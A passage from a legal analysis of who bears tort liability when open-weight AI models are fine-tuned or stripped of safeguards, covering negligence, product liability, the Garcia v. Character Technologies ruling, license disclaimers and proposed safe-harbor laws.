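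But moving liability wholly to the modifier would leave victims with nothing whenever the modifier was untraceable or had no money. A company could also evade liability by having a subsidiary with almost no assets do the fine-tuning, leaving victims to sue the subsidiary. Williams and colleagues have a similar worry about regulations that cover only original developers, since a company could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the company itself was forbidden to do. As Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Openness*, open release already lets companies distance themselves from misuse and shift its costs to the public.

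### Product liability and models given away for free

In a product liability claim, the victim usually has to show a defect, but may not have to show what the developer's staff did wrong. Ramakrishnan quotes a California jury instruction on defective design that is especially favorable to victims. Once the victim shows that the defendant supplied the product and that its design was a substantial factor in the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Putting that burden on the developer makes sense for AI, because the developer has the test results.

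But courts developed this body of law largely to protect consumers, and the victims of a modified model are often bystanders. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), which Ramakrishnan cites, a federal appeals court dismissed a claim against a fertilizer manufacturer after someone made its fertilizer into a weapon, because the victim could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. An attacker who strips a model's safeguards also gets a model that works as the attacker expects, so the power company would face the same difficulty. Not every state uses this test, but Ramakrishnan thinks the habit of judging a product from its user's point of view can influence courts more widely.

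Free release is a further obstacle because, in Ramakrishnan's view, whether it counts as commercial distribution depends on the developer's motive. A court could decide that it does if a company gives away a model to increase demand for something else it sells. Nobel and colleagues describe Meta's release of its Llama models as a self-interested business decision, so that release might well count. A university's release of a model purely for research almost certainly would not.

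Courts could extend product liability to noncommercial releases. But product liability normally reaches everyone in the chain of distribution, and Ramakrishnan warns that if giving a model away counted as distribution, a hobbyist who built a free application on it could be liable for a defect that only the original developer could have found.

Negligence law still applies to a model released for free, even if product liability law does not. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) traces the idea that open-source developers deserve immunity to a now-discredited legal doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. On this view, generosity and public benefit do not remove the ordinary reasons for requiring care. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated software to donated food and blood. Under the common law, giving food away did not shield the donor from liability if it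 was tainted, although legislatures later provided limited protection.

Others would be more lenient. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would exempt noncommercial, fully open-source AI to encourage its growth, but admits that openness may make misuse more likely. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, favors the same standards for open and proprietary AI, with a narrow exception for noncommercial research. Choi has the better argument, because the victim's injury is the same whether or not the attacker paid for the model. The public benefits of a free model still count in the developer's favor when a court decides whether releasing it was reasonable, but if the court weighs them and still finds the release careless, they are a poor reason to excuse it.

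The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product subject to liability without fault, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

### Component suppliers and Garcia v. Character Technologies

An original developer's model often becomes one part of someone else's product. The most relevant American ruling on suppliers of such parts concerns Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on the app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on language models at Google before leaving in 2021 to start the company.

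In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on May 21, 2025, that every claim could continue except one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The court treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for complaints about the ideas its characters expressed. Because the case had not reached trial, the court had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

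Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia replied that Google had supplied a component. Under Florida law, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. The maker is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, and that integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

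Garcia alleged that engineers had first built the underlying model at Google, that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialized chips and cloud services. The court held that these allegations were enough. It contrasted them with an earlier case in which designing car seats together with a carmaker did not amount to substantial participation, since most components are meant to work inside something else.

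The court also said that Google would not have supplied a component if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to Google's that Google had made public. This passage fits published research better than published weights, although an open-weight developer would naturally cite it. A modifier who downloads weights puts the developer's own work into the derivative, while someone who builds a similar model after reading a research paper borrows only an idea. The open-weight developer's better defense is that it had no part in the integration. The victim would then have to prove that the base model was itself defective.

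In the hospital case, giving the university the weights would probably not count as substantial participation. If the developer's engineers had spent months helping choose the medical data and fine-tune the model, the university's patient would have a much stronger claim.

The court let Garcia pursue a separate claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. She had to allege that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing and gave substantial help. She alleged that Google's own researchers had warned of dangers to users and that Google had tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. The court distinguished the Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which concerned services that Twitter offered to terrorists on the same terms as to everyone else. A developer that publishes the same files for everyone is closer to Twitter than to Google, and it usually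 knows nothing about the particular attacker.

The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, worried that the ruling might make anyone who supplies a language model strictly liable for harm done by other companies' products. Suppliers might then stop letting outsiders build on their models. The court's reasoning was narrower, relying on Google's unusually close involvement and excluding the mere use of public technology. But the rule on defective components doesn't require such involvement, so Goldman's concern has some basis.

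Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and denied creating any component of the app, in a statement to Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). No jury decided the point. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that Garcia had reached a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or ask to reopen the case, JURIST reported. The ruling therefore shows only that a claim against an upstream supplier can survive an early attempt to dismiss it.

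### The four test cases under each rule

The table assumes that the victim can prove causation.

| Rule | Hospital | Stripped safeguard | Added capability | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence for each party | University pays; developer pays too if it ignored grounds for suspicion or kept quiet about a known weakness | Attacker is liable; so is the developer if publishing the model was careless | Modifier and attacker are liable; a developer that filtered its data and tested the result probably is not | Modifier is liable; the claim against the developer may fail because the harm is emotional |
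| Strict liability for the developer | Developer pays even if blameless | Developer pays | Developer pays, despite its precautions | Developer pays if the law compensates the distress |
| Product liability | Developer pays only if it supplied the model commercially and the model was defective | Developer pays only if the release was commercial and the weak safeguards were a defect | Developer probably owes nothing, because the model was not defective when released | Developer pays only if the release was commercial, the model was defective and the law compensates the distress |
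| Modifier alone | University pays | Attacker is liable but probably cannot pay | Modifier is liable but probably cannot pay | Modifier pays, if anyone can find them |

Negligence gives the most sensible results in the first three cases because it distinguishes developers that ignored a danger from those that took it seriously. It does badly in the image case because the law is reluctant to compensate emotional harm, and making the developer strictly liable would not change that. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that different uses of AI and different kinds of harm call for different rules, including special rules made by legislatures. Intimate images are a good candidate for a special rule.

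### When the modifier cannot pay

Suppose a modified model causes $10 million of harm, and a jury assigns 30 percent of the fault to the original developer and 70 percent to the modifier. Under several liability, each owes only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole loss from either one. A defendant that pays more than its share can then recover the excess from the other through a contribution claim.

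If the modifier is a solvent company, the choice between these rules makes little difference to what the developer finally pays. A developer that paid the full $10 million could recover $7 million from the modifier and would bear only $3 million, the same as under several liability. If the modifier has no money, the contribution claim is worthless, and the choice of rule determines whether the victim or the developer bears the modifier's $7 million share.

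Some American states mix the two rules. A mixed rule might make the developer jointly liable for financial losses, such as medical bills and damaged property, but only severally liable for pain and distress. If the developer were 30 percent at fault for $6 million in financial losses and $4 million in pain and distress, it would owe all of the $6 million and 30 percent of the $4 million.

| Rule | Developer's final cost if the modifier can pay | Developer's cost if the modifier cannot pay | Victim's unpaid loss if the modifier cannot pay |
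|---|---|---|---|
| Several | $3 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| Joint and several | $3 million | $10 million | None |
| Mixed | $3 million | $7.2 million | $2.8 million |

The mixed rule would favor victims whose losses are financial. A power company could collect all of its financial losses from a careless developer. A person depicted in fake sexual images suffers mostly distress, so even if a court recognized the claim, they could collect little more than 30 percent of their damages from the developer.

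Modifiers who cause serious harm on purpose are likely to be anonymous, abroad, in prison or broke. Juries are also likely to blame them far more than they blame the developer. The first jury in Luis Liriano's case assigned only 5 percent of the responsibility to the maker of the meat grinder, although his employer had not meant to hurt anyone. With the same division here, several liability would give the victim $500,000 of the $10 million, while joint and several liability would make the developer pay the full amount, 20 times its share. Several liability would also encourage the developer to blame a modifier who is not in court to respond.

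The rule also affects how careful developers are. Suppose a $400,000 precaution would reduce the chance of the $10 million harm from 10 percent to 5 percent. A reasonable developer would take it, since it prevents $500,000 of expected harm. But if the modifier cannot pay and the developer is severally liable for 30 percent, a developer that skips the precaution expects to pay only $300,000, which is less than the precaution costs. Under joint and several liability, that developer expects to pay $1 million, so taking the precaution would save it money.

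A developer has little reason to complain about bearing a criminal's share of the liability when it was careless precisely because it failed to guard against that kind of crime. The risk that the attacker cannot pay is part of what it should have considered. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* similarly makes defendants who fail to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong jointly liable for the wrongdoer's share. That rule would be sensible for the stripped-safeguard case, and it would leave several liability available where both parties were merely careless, as in the hospital case, where the university could probably pay its share anyway.

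### Dividing duties by control and expertise

Several proposals try to settle in advance what each party should do, instead of leaving a jury to divide the fault afterwards. Williams and colleagues propose that regulators start with the original developer, requiring it to identify which modifications could make its model unacceptably dangerous and to adopt safeguards where feasible. Modifiers would at first receive only voluntary guidance, because they are so numerous and varied. The number of organizations on Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models grew from just over 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023.

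If modified models continued to cause harm, Williams and colleagues would consider binding duties for a small group of modifiers. The duties would apply only to people who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly made a significant change to its safeguards or had other reasons to think they had created an unacceptable risk. These people would have to register, then show either that the modification had not raised the risk too far or that they had taken adequate measures against it.

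Criminals would not register, but a regulator could act against someone who openly shared an unregistered model stripped of its safeguards before anyone used it to hurt people. Tort law applies only after an injury. The proposal also deals sensibly with careless modifiers, who would not have to repeat all of the original developer's testing. Its main weakness is the lack of money for victims, so courts would still need a rule for modifiers who cannot pay damages.

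In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg divide testing according to what each party knows. The original developer would test the base model in general conditions with standard measures, and the modifier would test the adapted version in the setting where people will use it. To decide when a modifier has changed a model enough to take over legal responsibility, they combine a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the change created or increased a risk. A modifier past that point would count as the new model's provider under the EU's AI Act and as its manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. Small companies would have simpler compliance duties but the same liability.

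This division works well for the hospital case, since only the university can test the model on its own kind of patients. Hacker and Holweg also suggest keeping a copy of the base model so that investigators can rerun it after something goes wrong. If the base model does not misbehave under standard conditions, they think it is reasonable to attribute the fault to the modification. That inference is unreliable when the modification removed a safeguard. The base model would refuse to help with a cyberattack and so pass the test, even though its developer had supplied the hacking ability. Investigators should also remove the refusals from a copy of the base model and compare the modified model with that copy.

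Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, argues that fine-tuning is "capability reconfiguration" rather than an ordinary use of a model, because it changes what the model will do, what risks it poses and which uses suit it. Zhang would base responsibility on the ability to control those changes. Whoever fine-tunes the model would owe a duty of care throughout the process, bear separate liability for the data, and have to disclose risks and keep records. An objective standard of foreseeability would apply to any expansion of the model's abilities.

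Zhang's approach corrects the assumption that a modifier is just another customer, and its record-keeping rule would help victims who now struggle to learn what a modifier did. The approach is most convincing when the modifier adds a new capability. But control over the last step is a poor measure of responsibility when a few dollars' worth of fine-tuning releases a latent capability, because the original developer controlled nearly everything that made the model dangerous.

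The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the nonprofit published for state legislatures in July 2026, puts much more of the burden on original developers. Like the proposed federal AI LEAD Act, it would treat AI as a product. The developer of a very capable model would count as its manufacturer unless someone else had made a "substantial alteration" that caused the harm. The developer would have to prove both that the alteration was made and that it caused the harm.

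The exception is narrow because an alteration counts only if it changed the model in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. The definition expressly excludes routine fine-tuning and any modification that the developer knew, or should have known, the release would make possible. Removing safeguards is so predictable that the developer in the stripped-safeguard case could almost never use the exception. Even the developer in the added-capability case might lose it, because its filtering suggests that it foresaw the modification.

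Losing the exception would not automatically make the developer liable, because the victim would still have to show that the model was defective. A court would consider, among other things, how well the safeguards resisted removal by fine-tuning and whether the developer had tested for this before publishing the weights. Following the state of the art would help the developer's case but would not guarantee that it won. No known safeguard reliably survives determined fine-tuning, so open-weight developers would face considerable uncertainty.

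If the model was defective, the developer, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a legal cause of the harm would be jointly and severally liable. In the $10 million example, the developer would therefore bear the loss if the modifier had disappeared. Those held liable could bring contribution claims against one another, based mainly on how much each had contributed to the harm. The bill would also void contracts that made other companies cover the developer's liability. Joint and several liability protects victims well, but a developer found only slightly responsible would have to pay for everyone else, including in cases with no deliberate attacker.

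The bill also would not help some victims. It applies only to models that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and that could cause serious harm without meaningful human control. A model that only generates images probably does not qualify, so the person in the fake sexual images would still have to rely on existing law.

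## License disclaimers and acceptable-use terms as protection from liability

An original developer facing a claim over a modified model may argue that its license made someone else responsible. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) quotes, for example, Google's 2024 terms for its open-weight Gemma models, which made users "solely responsible" for the models' outputs and for later uses of them. But a license is at most an agreement with the people who accept it, and the victim of a modified model usually has not accepted the license.

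### What each clause does

Licenses combine four kinds of clause that people often confuse. A disclaimer of warranty means the developer makes no promise about the quality of its model. A limit on damages reduces what the developer must pay even if it has done something wrong. An indemnity is the user's promise to cover the developer's losses, typically when someone else sues the developer over something the user did. An acceptable-use policy lists forbidden uses.

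Under the MIT License, a few paragraphs written for ordinary software, the developer supplies the software "as is" and accepts no liability in contract, tort or otherwise. The Apache License 2.0, which OpenAI chose for gpt-oss-120b, has similar terms, but its limit on damages does not apply where the law requires liability, such as for "deliberate and grossly negligent acts". It also has an indemnity, which applies only to people who redistribute the software and offer a warranty or accept liability of their own. Neither license forbids any particular use.

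Meta's Llama licenses contain all four clauses. Their limit on damages bars recovery only of lost profits and indirect losses. Users also promise to "indemnify and hold harmless" Meta against third-party claims over their use or distribution of the model. The Llama 2 policy, as Henderson and Lemley quote it, forbids using the model for violence, terrorism or the unlicensed practice of medicine, among other things.

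Chinese developers have released models both with and without license restrictions on use. DeepSeek's license for its V3 model, from December 2024, banned military use. A month later, the company released its R1 model under the MIT License, which has no list of banned uses.

### Modifiers, later users and strangers

The effect of a clause depends on who is suing.

| Clause | Modifier who accepted the license | Later user who never saw it | Injured stranger |
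|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer of warranty | Defeats most claims that the developer broke a promise about quality | Seldom matters, because the developer promised this person nothing | No effect |
| Limit on damages | Reduces or bars recovery, except for serious wrongdoing | Probably no effect | No effect |
| Indemnity | May oblige the modifier to repay the developer | No effect | Does not reduce the claim, but may change who finally pays |
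| Forbidden uses | May let the developer end the license or sue | Probably no effect | No effect on the right to sue, but possible evidence about the developer's care |

The clauses best protect a developer against claims by a modifier who clicked to accept them. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions, and a flaw in the base model leads the fine-tuned version to quote wrong prices, costing the company $2 million in profits. Under either the MIT License or Meta's terms, the company would probably recover nothing from a developer that had been merely careless.

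Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, disclaimers and waivers do not bar an otherwise valid product liability claim for harm that a new product causes to a person. If courts treated models as products, a user who accepted a license disclaiming liability could still sue over a bodily injury.

Many people who use a derivative have no agreement with the original developer. Both the MIT License and Meta's terms require anyone who passes the model on to include the license. But re-uploaded copies often lose their terms, and Henderson and Lemley report that one outside service let people use Stable Diffusion, an image generator, without showing any terms on the page. A modifier who drops the license may have broken a promise to the developer, but the next user has not necessarily made any promise.

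The power company in the stripped-safeguard case never downloaded the model, received nothing from the developer and gave up no rights. The developer and the attacker cannot bargain away the power company's right to sue, just as two drivers cannot agree to owe pedestrians nothing. Henderson and Lemley explain that intellectual property rights "operate against the world, but contracts don't." They are discussing why developers struggle to control strangers, but the same rule keeps developers from disclaiming liability to those strangers.

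An indemnity can still affect who bears the loss after the stranger has collected. In the earlier example of a $10 million harm, a contribution claim would let the developer recover $7 million from a solvent modifier. A broad enough indemnity would let the developer recover all $10 million, including the $3 million share for its own carelessness, although courts often require clear wording before they read an indemnity that way. An anonymous attacker would pay nothing under either claim. The clause is therefore most valuable in the hospital case, where the university has signed a contract and can pay.

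An indemnity can alarm small modifiers. Midjourney, whose image generator is closed, once told users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, it would "come find You and collect that money from You." At the time, researchers were testing whether such models reproduced copyrighted material. According to Henderson and Lemley, Midjourney removed the term after researchers complained that it discouraged their work.

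### Waivers of gross negligence

A person who signs a waiver still keeps some rights. The California Supreme Court's *Santa Barbara v. Super. Ct* (2007) concerned Katie Janeway, a 14-year-old with epilepsy who drowned at a city summer camp for children with developmental disabilities. Her mother had signed a form, printed in very small type, that released the city from liability for "any negligent act" and included an indemnity and a statement that she assumed the risk.

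The California Supreme Court held that a release of liability for future gross negligence in sports or recreation is generally unenforceable. Gross negligence means a lack of "even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary standards of conduct. According to the National Sea Grant Law Center's *City's Liability Waiver Invalid*, the court reasoned that such a release would leave an organization with little incentive to take even minimal care. The lower court had enforced the release for ordinary negligence, and the Supreme Court declined to decide that point.

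The case did not involve software, but the reason also applies to a model license. A developer that did no testing before publishing a model capable of attacking power grids might well be grossly negligent. One that tested seriously but misjudged the result would be at most ordinarily negligent, and its license would be more likely to protect it against claims by the modifier.

California courts sometimes refuse to enforce waivers of liability for ordinary negligence too. In *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), a research hospital made patients sign a waiver before treatment, and the court struck it down. The court considered whether the service was suitable for public regulation, practically necessary, and open to all. It also considered whether the provider had much stronger bargaining power, whether customers could pay more to keep their right to sue for negligence, and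 whether they came under the provider's control.

An open-weight license has some of these features. It is offered to anyone, on standard terms that hardly anyone can negotiate. But someone who modifies a model can usually choose a different one and runs the downloaded copy on their own computers, so they are in a much stronger position than a patient. A court would probably enforce a waiver of ordinary negligence against a company that had fine-tuned a free model. It should hesitate more if the company had no real alternative.

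Section 1668 of California's Civil Code, unchanged since 1872, also makes it against public policy for a contract to exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud, willful injury to others or "violation of law, whether willful or negligent". So if a statute requires a developer to test its model, a license should not protect the developer from liability for failing to test it, even if the failure was careless.

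A developer also cannot always avoid section 1668 by limiting damages instead of excluding them. *Limitations on damages for willful injury are prohibited by California Civil Code* (Axelrad, 2025) describes a food company whose manufacturer allegedly set out to copy its product. Their contract allowed only "direct damages and injunctive relief". In April 2025, the California Supreme Court unanimously held in *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc* (Liu, 2025) that such a clause cannot limit liability for intentional wrongdoing, because section 1668 also invalidates partial limits on damages for willful injury (Pillsbury, *California Supreme Court Bars Damages Limitations for Willful Injury*). Few original developers injure anyone willfully, so the ruling affects few of them.

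### Whether anyone owns the weights

Open licenses traditionally depend on copyright. Copying a protected program without permission is infringement, so the owner can permit copying on conditions and sue people who break them. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this works for model weights, because American copyright requires a human author and training sets the weights automatically. Copyright also does not protect procedures or methods of operation, and the weights work as a procedure. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, a modifier needs no permission to copy them and loses nothing when the developer withdraws permission.

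Henderson and Lemley distinguish model weights from the ones and zeros of ordinary software, which copyright protects even though people can't read them either. A computer translates those digits from a program that a person wrote, they argue, but nobody writes the weights. They also doubt that a developer could own its selection of training data, because collecting whatever is available on the internet takes little creativity and the United States has no separate right in databases. The software that runs a model may be protected, but users can easily replace it.

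Their argument is persuasive, but they offer it as a prediction rather than settled law. Developers make many deliberate choices about data and training, and a court might give those choices more weight.

Without copyright, developers can still rely on contract. Downloading Llama from Meta's official source requires a click to accept the terms, which most American courts would treat as agreement. But federal copyright law sometimes overrides contracts that create something like a copyright where none exists, and appeals courts disagree about when. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a license for a database, reasoning that a simple contract is not equivalent to copyright. The federal appeals court in New York has been more willing to set such contracts aside. Henderson and Lemley think courts are more likely to enforce bans on harmful uses than bans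 on building competing models, because the former protect the public and do more than control copying.

The lack of copyright could also weaken the clauses that protect the developer. Many people download models under the MIT License without clicking to accept anything, so the developer would argue that they accepted the disclaimer in return for permission to use the model. That argument is much weaker if they needed no permission. The words "as is" would still warn readers not to assume that the model is reliable, but a warning alone does not mean that they have given up their legal claims.

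### The record of enforcement

In early 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. Companies with closed models had at least suspended accounts. OpenAI, for example, banned a developer who had used its model to build an imitation of the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Meta sent takedown notices to unofficial sites hosting its first Llama model, but gave up as copies spread and people contested the notices.

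Licenses for Stable Diffusion forbade uses such as harassing others. Many people plainly broke them by making sexual images, but no developer sued. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make nonconsensual intimate images. The lawsuit relied on California's business law rather than a developer's license.

Cost does not fully explain the developers' inaction, since some of them are among the world's largest companies. Henderson and Lemley suggest another reason. Developers collect training data from websites whose terms may forbid it, and a court ruling that upholds license terms could strengthen those websites' claims against the developers.

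If a developer can't enforce its license terms, other laws probably won't stop people from removing a model's safeguards. The federal computer-hacking statute punishes people who enter systems or files they have no right to enter, but a person who strips the safeguards from downloaded weights already has the whole model. The US Copyright Office has also taken the position that bypassing a model's safeguards does not violate the ban on breaking digital locks. Henderson and Lemley recommend that legislatures prohibit harmful uses directly and that developers put more effort into technical safeguards. A license term that the original developer has never enforced, and may be unable to enforce, is therefore weak evidence that it took care to prevent harm.

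### Whether a list of forbidden uses helps the developer

Developers present their lists of prohibited uses as evidence of care. When a US government agency asked about the risks of open models in 2024, Meta cited its guides for responsible use and its ban on certain high-risk uses of Llama 2. Stability AI first described filtering its training data and adjusting its models' behavior, and mentioned its license terms last. A jury should find an answer like Stability AI's more convincing, if the technical work was real, because a filter affects even people who never read the license.

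A list of banned uses can still prevent some harm. One widely used family of licenses forbids using a model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation," so a university that downloaded such a model to diagnose patients would have been warned. In the hospital case, though, the developer gave the university the weights for that purpose, so a standard ban on medical use would do little to protect the developer.

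The victim's lawyer could argue from the list that a developer that banned cyberattacks must have foreseen them. That is true but adds little, since anyone could foresee that criminals would want such a model. Most large companies also ban similar uses, so the developer may simply have copied a particular ban from a competitor. Courts should not treat the list as an admission of fault, because developers would then have a reason to delete it, and careless modifiers would lose a useful warning.

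A ban on a use hurts the developer more when the developer could have backed it with a safeguard and did not. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily gave medical, financial and legal advice that their developers' terms restricted. A victim could fairly ask why a company thought a use dangerous enough to forbid but did not train its model to refuse. In some cases, a written rule may be the only precaution left. For example, no filter can reliably block a fraudulent e-mail that looks just like an honest one. But a written rule is a poor substitute for filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data when the developer could have done so.

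### SB 1047's rule against waiving or shifting liability

Section 22606(c) of *SB 1047* would have voided contract terms that sought to "waive, preclude, or burden the enforcement of" liability for violating the act, or that shifted this liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products or services. The rule would have covered both standard-form and negotiated contracts.

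A disclaimer of warranty would mostly have survived, because saying that a model may not work well does not waive liability for a catastrophe. A limit on damages would have been void for violations of the act. Voiding the limit would have changed little for civil penalties, since no user could waive the state's claim to them, but it might have mattered more if the attorney general had sought damages for the losses of people who had accepted the license.

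Section 22606(c) would have weakened the indemnity more than any other license term. If a court had imposed a $40 million penalty on a developer for publishing a dangerous model, the developer could not have used its license to recover the money from a modifier. The developer could still have sought contribution based on the modifier's own fault, where other law allowed this, because such a claim does not depend on a contract. The section would also have allowed insurance, since an insurer takes on the risk in return for a premium, not for access to the model.

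Under the act, developers could have kept their lists of forbidden uses, but they could not have used a clause to shift responsibility for their own violations to anyone who ignored those lists. A list alone would have done little to show reasonable care under the factors the act set out for courts.

The rule was sensible for catastrophic harm. Few modifiers could pay for a catastrophe, and a developer that expected to pass the cost to them would have had less reason to prevent one. The rule also stopped a large, well-informed partner from accepting the risk in exchange for a lower price. That is a drawback, but a small one if the partner could not have covered the loss anyway.

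Section 22606(c) applied only to liability under the act, so the same indemnity could still have covered an ordinary negligence claim, such as the misdiagnosed patient's. Part of the new rule was redundant because California's section 1668 already barred contracts that excused violations of law. The new rule's ban on shifting liability was clearer than anything in section 1668, and some later bills include similar bans.

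Section 22606(c) also addressed companies that tried to avoid liability through their corporate structure instead of their licenses. A court would have had to disregard the separation between related companies and hold them jointly and severally liable, as far as the law allowed, if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and this would have frustrated recovery. A developer could not have escaped liability simply by having a subsidiary with no assets release the model.

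## Safe harbors that protect the original developer after modification

Unlike a license, legislation can take away a stranger's right to sue. A safe harbor shields people from liability if they meet stated conditions. Legislators have three main designs for protecting original developers. A cutoff ends the developer's responsibility once someone has changed the model by more than a set amount or in a specified way. Conditional immunity protects a developer that met certain standards, usually before release, whatever other people do with the model afterwards. An open-source exemption protects a developer because of how it released the model.

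A safe harbor can stop a victim from bringing an ordinary negligence claim. Only the attorney general can enforce the recent laws on advanced AI in California, New York and Illinois, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. That restriction gives victims no new right to sue, but it is not a safe harbor because it does not by itself prevent a negligence claim.

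Some rules remove protection from the modifier instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), a bill that a state senator introduced in February, would make a business that deploys an AI product liable as a developer if it makes a "material and substantial change" to the product. The original developer may still be liable, because both companies may be at fault.

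### Cutoffs and cheap changes

Under SB 1047, a modifier who did a very large and expensive fine-tuning run took over the developer's duties. A legislature could use a similar threshold to end the original developer's liability. The table shows two simple cutoffs, $10 million and $100 spent on fine-tuning. "Answerable" means only that a victim may sue and try to prove carelessness.

| Change to the model | Cost | Main source of the danger | Developer under a $10 million cutoff | Developer under a $100 cutoff |
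|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker strips the refusals from a model that can already hack | $2.50 | Base model | Answerable | Answerable |
| A modifier restores knowledge of viruses that the developer had filtered out | $500 | Modifier's data | Answerable | Protected |
| A company teaches the hacking model Finnish, and an attacker then strips its refusals | $30 million | Base model | Protected | Protected |

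The high cutoff doesn't protect the developer that filtered its data, because nobody needs to spend $10 million to undo the filtering. It does protect the developer in the last row, for no good reason, since learning Finnish had nothing to do with the attack. The low cutoff gives sensible results in the first two rows only because stripping a model is so cheap. If an attacker needlessly spent $150 on the same job, the developer would no longer be responsible for an ability it had built.

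Cutoffs based on the kind of modification avoid some of this arbitrariness. New York's judge-made *Robinson* rule, from the plastic-molding machine case, is one example. It protects the maker of a safe product after someone destroys a key safety feature. For AI, it is hard to decide what counts as a substantial change. Removing a model's refusals is a trivial change if a court measures the training involved, but a major one if it measures the effect. If courts measure the effect, developers with the weakest safeguards gain protection most easily, because those safeguards are the easiest to remove.

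### Immunity for tools that professionals use

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming proposed a narrow, conditional immunity in June 2025. U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, would make developers "immune from civil liability for errors" by an AI product when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. Before deployment, the developer would have to publish a description of the product's training data, tests and limitations, publish the instructions that shape its behavior, and tell professionals about known failure modes. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

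Senator Lummis's office (2025), in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, denied that her bill grants "blanket immunity" and stressed that professionals would remain responsible for their advice. This is an advantage over broader shields because a patient could still sue the doctor.

The act would fit the hospital case best, but imperfectly. It counts anyone who modifies a product as a developer, so the university would have to publish its own documents to gain immunity. The original developer would have documented only the base model, and the act does not make clear whether that is enough for immunity when the error comes from the university's version.

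If the original developer did qualify, it would have 30 days to update its documents after discovering a serious new failure mode. Suppose it learned on June 1 that medical fine-tuning makes the model overconfident, and a doctor relying on the model misdiagnosed a patient on June 20. The developer would still be immune if it had been merely careless, even though it could have e-mailed the university on June 1.

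The RISE Act would not protect the developer in either the stripped-safeguard or the added-capability case, because the attackers are not professionals serving clients. The bill also appears to have stalled. The American Institute of Physics's tracking page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors and no action after the bill's introduction.

### Immunity for catastrophes

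OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that shields developers from liability for much larger harms, as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) provides that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly. The developer must also have published a safety protocol, followed that protocol before release, and published a report summarizing its risk assessments at the time of release.

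The bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computation. It defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model with "no meaningful human intervention" that would be a crime if a person did it.

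These definitions have odd results. A careless developer could owe damages for a biological attack that seriously injured 99 people but nothing for one that seriously injured 100. In the stripped-safeguard case, the developer would probably get no protection if the attacker directed the hacking step by step, because that would be meaningful human intervention, but could be immune if the model ran the attack by itself and did enough damage.

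SB 3444 covers the added-capability case more clearly, because a biological weapon counts however closely a human was involved. But the developer could be protected without having filtered its data. The bill mentions modification only in connection with keeping unreleased weights secure, and it does not require the protocol to include tests of what happens after fine-tuning. Developers must describe monitoring after release only for models they deploy themselves. A developer that filtered its data and one that did not could therefore receive the same immunity if both had published and followed their protocols.

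To claim the shield, a developer might also have to argue that its own model materially enabled the attack, because otherwise the harm would not be "critical" and the ordinary rules would apply. The victim would be trying to prove much the same thing to establish causation.

The exception for recklessness preserves some claims. A developer might well be reckless if it published a model after its own tests showed that $2.50 of fine-tuning would make the model assist bioterrorists. But recklessness usually requires awareness of the risk, so a developer that never ran the test would be safer from liability. Under negligence law, the victim could at least argue that the developer should have known about the risk.

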